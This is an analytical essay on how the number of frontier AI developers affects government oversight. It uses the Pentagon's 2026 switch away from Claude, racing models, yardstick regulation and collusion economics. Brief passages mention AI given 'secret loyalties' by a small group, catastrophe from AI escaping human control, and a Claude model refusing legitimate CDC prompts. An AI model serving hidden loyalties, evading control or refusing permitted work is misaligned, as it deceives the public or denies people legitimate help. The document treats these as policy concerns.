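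The details are invented, and the sequence requires nearly everything to go wrong. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026 despite the dispute, so government pressure alone does not start such a decline. jhallard also concedes that an older model is good enough for some military work. But the basic difficulty is real. Unlike a seized factory, which can go on making the same steel, a seized model is useful only until better ones appear, and the government still needs the researchers, who can resign, to build those.

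### Whether the Pentagon replaced Claude

Replacing the supplier was the milder option. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems. On 10 September Michael said that 90% of the classified work had been moved and that he expected to finish by the end of the month. Vincent reported that the work on the Maven targeting platform had moved months earlier.

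Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. He was reporting impressions rather than test results, and his own memorandum had justified the ban. Toh and Mullins were more doubtful in late October. They pointed to press reports that the military was relying more on OpenAI but struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. But at least two of the reports they cite for the struggle date from March, when the removal had only just begun, so they are weak evidence of the position in September.

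The government's interest in Anthropic's newest model is stronger evidence that the substitutes were incomplete. In April the company announced Mythos, which it first offered for defensive cybersecurity. Around that time, according to news reports cited in Lin's order, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using it. Lin found that the government was still discussing work on Mythos with Anthropic in August, six months after Trump declared that it did not need or want the company's technology. The Pentagon could evidently replace Claude for many tasks, but parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's latest model for cybersecurity.

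The Pentagon could carry out its threat because there were several developers. Hegseth made this point to Amodei when he mentioned the other vendors. The Army could not do the same with Raytheon's Patriot. The move also took only about seven months, whereas the Pentagon still had no replacement for IBM's chip plants years after their sale.

But seven months is a long time for the Pentagon to depend on a supplier it had just called a threat. Claude had become part of other contractors' systems as well as the Pentagon's own, and the department had used no other model for its classified work. It ordered Anthropic to keep providing the service during a war, which suggests that it could not have switched at once. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch if it preferred another company, and a less cooperative supplier could have made the move harder.

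The Pentagon could leave Anthropic because a second supplier was available, but that supplier was not on its classified networks, so lock-in delayed the switch. More developers would not have shortened the delay unless the Pentagon had already prepared one of them to take over.

The delay was also less dangerous than it sounds because the Pentagon runs a fixed copy of Claude, which Anthropic cannot alter or switch off remotely. If Anthropic had withdrawn on 27 February, the installed copies would have kept working, though without newer versions or help from the company's engineers. A buyer that uses a model over the internet, on the developer's own computers, has no such protection.

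The ban also drew interest to small military AI companies, which describe a surge of calls from officials and investors who had previously ignored them (Stone, 2026, *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*). One of them, Smack Technologies, had 19 employees. Companies of that size are unlikely to train a frontier model, but they can build military software that works with more than one such model.

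Even with a competing supplier, the Pentagon did not get everything it had demanded. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Amodei dismissed the agreement's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo, current and former OpenAI employees also objected, and some customers deleted ChatGPT. The following Monday, OpenAI said it had amended the contract to prohibit domestic surveillance using commercially obtained data, as Palazzolo reported for The Information. The Pentagon thus accepted a limit from OpenAI that was close to part of what it had refused to accept from Anthropic. Differences in wording may matter a great deal, but the public could not compare the full contracts.

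### What renting does to inspection

Some terms of the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI became public in September 2026, when The Intercept (2026) obtained more than 400 pages about them through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The pages include later amendments, and many are heavily redacted. By contrast, taxpayers can look up what the Pentagon pays for a fighter without going to court.

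The Pentagon asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). A customer that rents a commercial model also gets its developer's choices about what to refuse. In 2025 an ordinary version of Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, presumably because questions about dangerous diseases can look like questions about weapons. Anthropic and its partners then changed the arrangement. A low refusal rate avoids this problem but removes a safeguard, so the buyer has to do more of its own checking.

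Under the contracts, the Pentagon also relied on developers for warnings. The companies were to provide "risk forecasting", meaning predictions of the dangers their own next models might pose. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, called the premise that developers are good at this dubious, and said its implications were dangerous.

Developers know their unreleased models best, so it is sensible to ask them, but they have a commercial interest in the answer, as Raytheon did when it estimated its costs. The Pentagon could ask AI developers to certify their test results, as missile makers must certify their cost data. Parts of the contracts are redacted, so the public can't tell whether they already require this.

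A government that rents a model can still inspect it in part. Before the Pentagon uses a new version of Claude, its own staff and outside cloud companies test it on prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of humans and other models. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Since the installed copy cannot change, the results stay valid until someone replaces it, so it is easier to inspect than software that updates every week. The Pentagon can learn from these tests only what the model does, not why, and would need Anthropic's help to learn how it was trained.

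A model is also only part of what the military rents. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find targets and other intelligence in large amounts of data, with Google as its main partner. When Google withdrew, Palantir took over its contract. The resulting Maven Smart System combines data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web with tools that turn the data into recommendations, including possible targets. Those tools include language models from OpenAI and others. The military licenses the platform from Palantir, which owns it.

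If Maven recommends the wrong building, the error may have come from an old database entry, the software that matched the entry to an image, the language model that summarised the result, or the officer who approved it. An investigator has to reconstruct the whole sequence. The Pentagon could open the code and repeat each step if it owned the platform, but as a licensee it can do so only as far as its contract with Palantir allows. It may also need a second company's help to examine the language model.

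Toh and Mullins argue that renting AI limits the military's ability to oversee the models, algorithms and data that guide its decisions. They are right about the legal position, although a well-drafted licence could include access to code, data and activity logs. Owning these would help little if the department had no engineers who could read them. The Pentagon has the most leverage to demand such rights before it chooses a supplier, as with repair manuals for the F-35.

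The Pentagon moved Maven from Claude to other models within months because Palantir's software could work with several. Palantir still owned the platform, and replacing Palantir would mean moving the data and the software that connects them, and retraining everyone who uses the system. If Palantir refused an inspection that its contract did not require, the Pentagon would find it much harder to threaten to leave than it did with Anthropic.

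## Whether fewer developers are easier to oversee

A government overseeing four frontier AI developers has to inspect four companies and protect four sets of model weights from spies. If the four merged, the same inspectors could spend four times as long on the remaining company, but they could no longer compare it with others. That loss would be serious, because there is no agreed measure of how safe a developer ought to be.

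### Security and racing

A thief who wants a frontier model needs only one developer's defences to fail. Suppose each of four developers has a 5% chance of losing its weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is

$$1-(1-0.05)^4 \approx 0.185$$

A single project with the same defences would have a 5% chance, and it could spend all four security budgets on them.

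Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider this argument in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They ask whether Western countries should combine all their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) into one project, where AGI means AI that can do essentially any economically useful task a person can. They agree that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, but expect it to attract more serious attacks, and sooner. In the example, the benefit would vanish if being a more attractive target raised the project's own risk to 18.5%. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than the companies it replaced. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would do more to keep the model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended target and would have more reason to try. They see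 no reason in principle why the US government could not secure several companies, though they admit that they are not security experts.

A single project would have no Western competitor. Hadshar and Davidson expect this to help, but perhaps not by much, since teams inside one project can still compete and regulation can slow several companies down. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because companies look for flaws in each other's models and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

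Merging AI developers could ease a race with China or intensify it. If the United States pooled its chips in one project, it might gain a longer lead, and with it time to pause when AI became dangerous. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, and politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it hard to pause.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a project controlled by several governments and modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Nine founding countries would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to develop AGI. The monopoly would let the developer slow down, even if only for a few months at a time. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide routine matters. Releasing a model would require two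 thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders, and each founder's leaders could shut down the data centres.

Under this plan, several governments would watch one project, whereas today one government watches several developers. The plan's author tentatively favours it over well-regulated private development, despite worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. Since first writing it, the author has become more hesitant because it now seems more likely that AI improving its own software will speed up AI progress only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to work out how to keep AI's goals in line with human intentions.

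### The number of teams in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how the number of competitors affects safety when n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). A team's score is its ability minus its level of precaution, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

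Suppose that no team knows how able anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its precautions by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and taking a win from a rival is worth se. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss:

$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}, \quad\text{so}\quad s=\frac{\mu}{en} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{risk of disaster}=1-\frac{\mu}{en}$$

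If μ is at least as large as en, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero. Otherwise the risk rises with the number of teams, because each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about how its own AI would turn out. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, both teams in a two-team race take full precautions, but in a five-team race each team chooses s = 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%.

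The table applies the paper's formulas to two and five teams, with e = 0.5. When μ = 1, a team can gain as much by dropping all its precautions as by having the greatest possible ability, but when μ = 5, ability matters far more.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own ability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
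| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Fewer teams are usually safer, but five are safer than two when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than carelessness for winning. Under these conditions, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Developers are safest when they don't know how capable any of them is, so a regulator that published how close each one was to a breakthrough might make the race more dangerous. It could avoid this by publishing the results of safety tests and keeping progress reports confidential.

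The model exaggerates the pressure on today's developers because it assumes a race that ends when one developer wins. In practice, leading AI developers overtake each other every few months, and a company that causes an accident can lose customers or face a lawsuit. The model also leaves out regulators. It still gives a good reason to expect more corner-cutting when there are more competitors, but its percentages are not forecasts.

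### Concentrated power

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that a single Western project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing developers have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's misconduct. Without competitors, a small group could more easily give an AI "secret loyalties", so that it served the group while appearing to serve everyone. A monopoly would also have less reason to sell its best models to the public, and would probably work more closely with the government than several companies could.

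A well-designed project could have strong internal checks and let other companies adapt and sell its models. But Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring these policies. Eliminating independent competitors would be harder for it than ignoring a policy.

Hadshar and Davidson stress that they could be wrong, and their conclusion depends heavily on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AI escaping human control is below 10%, which is lower than many people who study the subject would put it. Someone who thought such a catastrophe much likelier, and thought a single project would prevent it, might accept the concentration of power to get that protection. Hadshar and Davidson also expect the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement, one project or several, to matter more than the number of projects.

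Closeness to the government is the biggest worry for oversight. Officials who run a project are poorly placed to inspect it, because its failures would be their own. The international plan is meant to solve this by giving other countries a vote, but those countries' governments would also own the project and share its profits.

### What an overseer learns by comparing firms

Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed a way to regulate monopolies without knowing what their costs should be. The regulator sets each firm's price according to the costs of similar firms. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, applies much the same principle by paying hospitals a standard amount for each type of case.

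In the version that Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2015), in *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices*, call a discriminatory yardstick, a firm's price is the average cost of all the others. For N firms of equal size, firm i receives

$$p_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}c_j$$

where c is a firm's cost per unit. Take four firms with costs of 90, 95, 100 and 115:

| Firm | Its own cost | Price it receives (average cost of the others) | Profit per unit |
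|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 103.3 | 13.3 |
| B | 95 | 101.7 | 6.7 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 115 | 95 | −20 |

If D cuts its cost to 105, it still receives 95, so its loss halves from 20 to 10. It keeps the whole saving, whereas under a cost-plus contract it would pass the saving on to the buyer. The regulator does not need to know where D was wasting money, because D has a strong incentive to find out.

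Now suppose only A and D are left. A receives 115 and makes 25 on each unit, while D receives 90 and loses 25. The regulator can't tell whether D is wasteful or has harder work to do. If B and C were still in business, with costs of 95 and 100, D would look like the outlier. The price is also easier to manipulate. If A pads its costs by 10, D's price rises by 10, compared with 3.3 when there were four firms.

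If only one firm survives, the regulator has no other firms' figures to average and has to rely on that firm's own accounts, as the Army did when it bought the Patriot from Raytheon.

British law protects the water regulator's ability to compare companies, separately from customers' choice. Each water company in England and Wales has a near-monopoly in its area, so a merger between two of them does not reduce customers' choice. But the regulator, Ofwat, sets prices and service targets by comparing companies. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, must therefore consider whether a water merger would weaken Ofwat's ability to make those comparisons.

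The CMA's *Completed Acquisition by Pennon Group Plc of Sumisho Osaka Gas Water UK* (2024) concerned one of the 16 remaining water companies, which supplied about 750,000 people. The CMA found a realistic prospect that the purchase would harm Ofwat's ability to compare companies, and gave Pennon ten days to offer a remedy. Losing any company would make Ofwat's cost estimates less precise. This one was also useful in comparisons because of unusual features such as the size of its average bill, so the merger could do more damage than the loss of one company in 16 normally would.

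### Comparing safety tests and incident reports

An overseer of AI could compare developers in the same way. Suppose a regulator makes the same 1,000 attempts to get help with a weapon from each of four developers' models, and the models provide it 9, 10, 11 and 60 times. If the fourth developer were the only one, the regulator might accept 60 as the best that current methods allow. The other results show that developers can do much better, and the regulator can ask the fourth why its number is higher.

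Incident reports need more care. If three developers report 40, 45 and 50 incidents per billion requests and the fourth reports 2, the fourth may be much safer or may hardly be looking for incidents. Inspectors can't tell which from the comparison, but it gives them a reason to examine that developer next. A regulator that punished high incident counts, as it would punish high costs under the yardstick, would encourage developers to report less.

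Comparing developers also doesn't reveal risks they all share. If all four models give in 300 times out of 1,000, each looks average. A regulator therefore needs fixed limits as well, at least for the most dangerous abilities.

The developers may also all miss the same flaw. They use similar training methods, learn from much of the same public text and hire each other's staff. Suppose each developer has a 20% chance of missing a given flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four miss it is

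$$0.2^4=0.0016$$

or 0.16%. But suppose that half of that 20% comes from a shared blind spot, so that there is a 10% chance that none of them can see the flaw. The chance that all four miss it is then at least 10%, more than sixty times as high. A fifth developer working in the same way would hardly lower it.

Overseers benefit more from variety in developers' methods than from additional developers that work alike. A merger therefore harms oversight more if it removes a developer with an unusual approach to training or testing than if it removes a near copy of another company. Similarly, an unusual water company was especially useful to Ofwat. Independent testers can supply some of the missing variety if they don't simply reuse the developers' own tests.

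### Why agreement is easier among a few

With fewer companies, it is easier to make and keep an agreement, whether it concerns safety or prices. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, set out the standard model for prices in a report to the European Commission. N equal firms share a yearly profit π by keeping prices high. Any firm can take the whole profit for a year by slightly undercutting the others, but they respond with a price war that leaves everyone with nothing from then on. A firm values next year's profit at δ times this year's, where δ (the discount factor) is below 1. It keeps to the high price if

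$$\frac{\pi}{N}\left(1+\delta+\delta^2+\dots\right)\ge\pi, \quad\text{which means}\quad \delta\ge 1-\frac{1}{N}$$

The threshold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.75 for four and 0.98 for 51, the number in the well-known count of defence contractors. With 51 firms, each gets so little from the agreement that even a fairly patient one would rather cheat, but with two, a firm would cheat only if it valued next year's profit at less than half of this year's.

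The formula assumes that the firms sell identical products at identical costs, that each can supply the whole market, and that they see one another's prices immediately. It also assumes that demand is steady, no new firms enter, and the competition has no known end. The formula gives a condition under which collusion is possible, but Ivaldi and colleagues caution that the theory can't predict which industries will collude.

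It also depends heavily on how often firms can respond. At an interest rate of 10% a year, the discount factor from one month to the next is about 0.992, so 51 firms that changed prices monthly would pass the test. In practice, that many firms would struggle to settle on a price without meeting or to work out who had cheated. The formula leaves out both difficulties.

Innovation makes collusion harder. If there is a 30% chance each year that a newcomer's invention drives two colluding firms out of the market, the threshold for collusion rises from 0.5 to 0.71. At 50% it reaches 1 and collusion becomes impossible. Growth makes collusion easier if it attracts no newcomers, because future profits are larger. In a market that doubles every year, the threshold for two firms falls to 0.25. AI has both rapid growth and rapid innovation, so it is hard to judge which effect is stronger.

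The same arithmetic could apply to a safety pact. Suppose four developers agree to finish a set of tests before each release, and split $40 billion a year in profit equally while the pact holds. A developer that skips the tests takes the whole $40 billion for one year, after which the pact collapses and profits disappear. Each developer keeps to the pact if δ, the value it places on a dollar of profit next year relative to a dollar now, is at least 0.75. With two developers, the threshold would again be 0.5, and each would have only one other developer to monitor instead of three.

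But these conditions are harder to meet for an agreement on safety than for one on prices. A developer can see a competitor's prices on its website, but a skipped test may stay hidden until something goes wrong. The threat of retaliation also won't deter a developer that can gain a permanent lead by cheating, as the winner does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. And high prices directly raise the members' profits, whereas much of the benefit of careful testing goes to the public. Having fewer developers is therefore more likely to help a price cartel than a safety pact. A safety pact may also need legal backing, such as the narrow antitrust waiver that Anthropic's chief executive requested.

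Firms can also collude against a yardstick. If the four firms in the earlier example all let their costs rise to 115, each receives 115 and none has to economise. In the model by Dijkstra and colleagues, the threshold for this kind of collusion under the discriminatory yardstick is 0.5 however many firms there are. *Industry structure and collusion with uniform yardstick competition* (Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder, 2017) studies a yardstick based on the average cost of all firms, including the one whose price the regulator is setting. It finds that adding firms of equal size may even make collusion easier, and its laboratory experiment suggested a stronger effect than the theory did. Differences in size made collusion harder.

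AI developers could all choose the same undemanding safety tests without discussing it. Having more developers would not prevent this, but a regulator would have a better chance of preventing it if it wrote the tests itself.

### How both cases fare against the defence record

Pentagon officials don't seem to have learned more about contractors' costs after the mergers of the 1990s, even though they had fewer suppliers to oversee. Mergers delayed the updating of overhead rates, and some of the worst audit failures of later years involved products with only one maker. But the Pentagon was also halving its acquisition workforce in the 1990s, so it is unclear from this record what would have happened if the same number of officials had overseen fewer companies.

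The record provides even less evidence about racing. The Pentagon decided when to hold a competition and which tests a weapon had to pass before entering service, so its suppliers could not move faster than it allowed. AI developers, by contrast, can release a model to millions of people whenever they choose. The argument that fewer competitors would be more careful is therefore stronger for AI than for arms makers, but the mergers of the 1990s did not test it.

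The Pentagon hoped the 2006 rocket venture would make launches more reliable, which is the nearest thing to a safety argument for having fewer defence suppliers. But the venture also left the Pentagon without an alternative supplier.

The defence record better supports the case for more suppliers, but mostly where companies made the same thing, such as night-vision tubes or tank ammunition. In both of those cases, companies submitted rival bids, which are more useful to a buyer than a comparison of costs because the buyer can accept the lower bid.

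Most large weapons are harder to compare than AI models. An overseer can't judge a missile maker's costs from a submarine builder's, and even two fighters may differ too much for a useful comparison. AI models are more alike, and a tester can ask them all the same thousand questions in a day. A merger of AI developers could therefore deprive an overseer of more useful comparisons than many of the defence mergers did.

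Price collusion may also be easier in AI than in defence, because AI developers publish many of their prices and can change them within days, so they can respond quickly to a rival that cheats. Makers of a large weapon might set prices only about once every ten years, which would let a cheat profit for a decade before anyone responds. Under Ivaldi and colleagues' formula, two firms that set prices this rarely can sustain collusion only if their yearly discount factor is at least 0.93.

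### The overseer's own skill and legal powers

British water regulation failed even though Ofwat had 16 companies to compare and a law to protect the comparisons. The Independent Water Commission, which the government set up to review the system, found that Ofwat relied heavily on these comparisons. In *Speech on the Independent Water Commission final report*, the commission's chair, Cunliffe, judged that Ofwat had pushed this approach past the point where it worked, and perhaps until it did harm.

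Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, had neither the powers nor the expertise to supervise water companies' finances, and some owners made decisions that damaged their own companies. The Environment Agency, which polices pollution in England, lacked staff and technology, and the companies took their own samples. Jon Cunliffe, who led a 2025 review of the industry, wants Ofwat's comparisons between companies to continue, but with specialists who know each company well and can step in early. Lawmakers could make the same mistake with AI if they assumed that several developers would keep each other safe and left the regulator to rely on the developers' own reports.

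Changing the number of companies does not give the government skills or powers it lacks. The officers who could not compel TransDigm to provide cost data would have had no more power over ten such companies. The US government's AI testing centre likewise needs developers' consent to test their models, and a merger between developers would not give it the right to test without that consent.

Fewer developers would let a small inspectorate examine each one more closely. An inspectorate of 60 could assign 15 people to each of four developers, or 30 to each of two. But the government could also assign 30 to each of four by hiring 60 more inspectors. At $500,000 each, they would cost $30 million a year, less than a sixth of the maximum value of a single developer's 2025 contract with the Pentagon. Qualified people may be hard to find at that salary, since the developers want to hire them too,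 but hiring is easier to reverse than a merger, and it leaves the inspectors with four developers to compare.

The number of developers affects which penalties the overseer can use. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic in 2026, but a government that depended on a single project would have had to negotiate.
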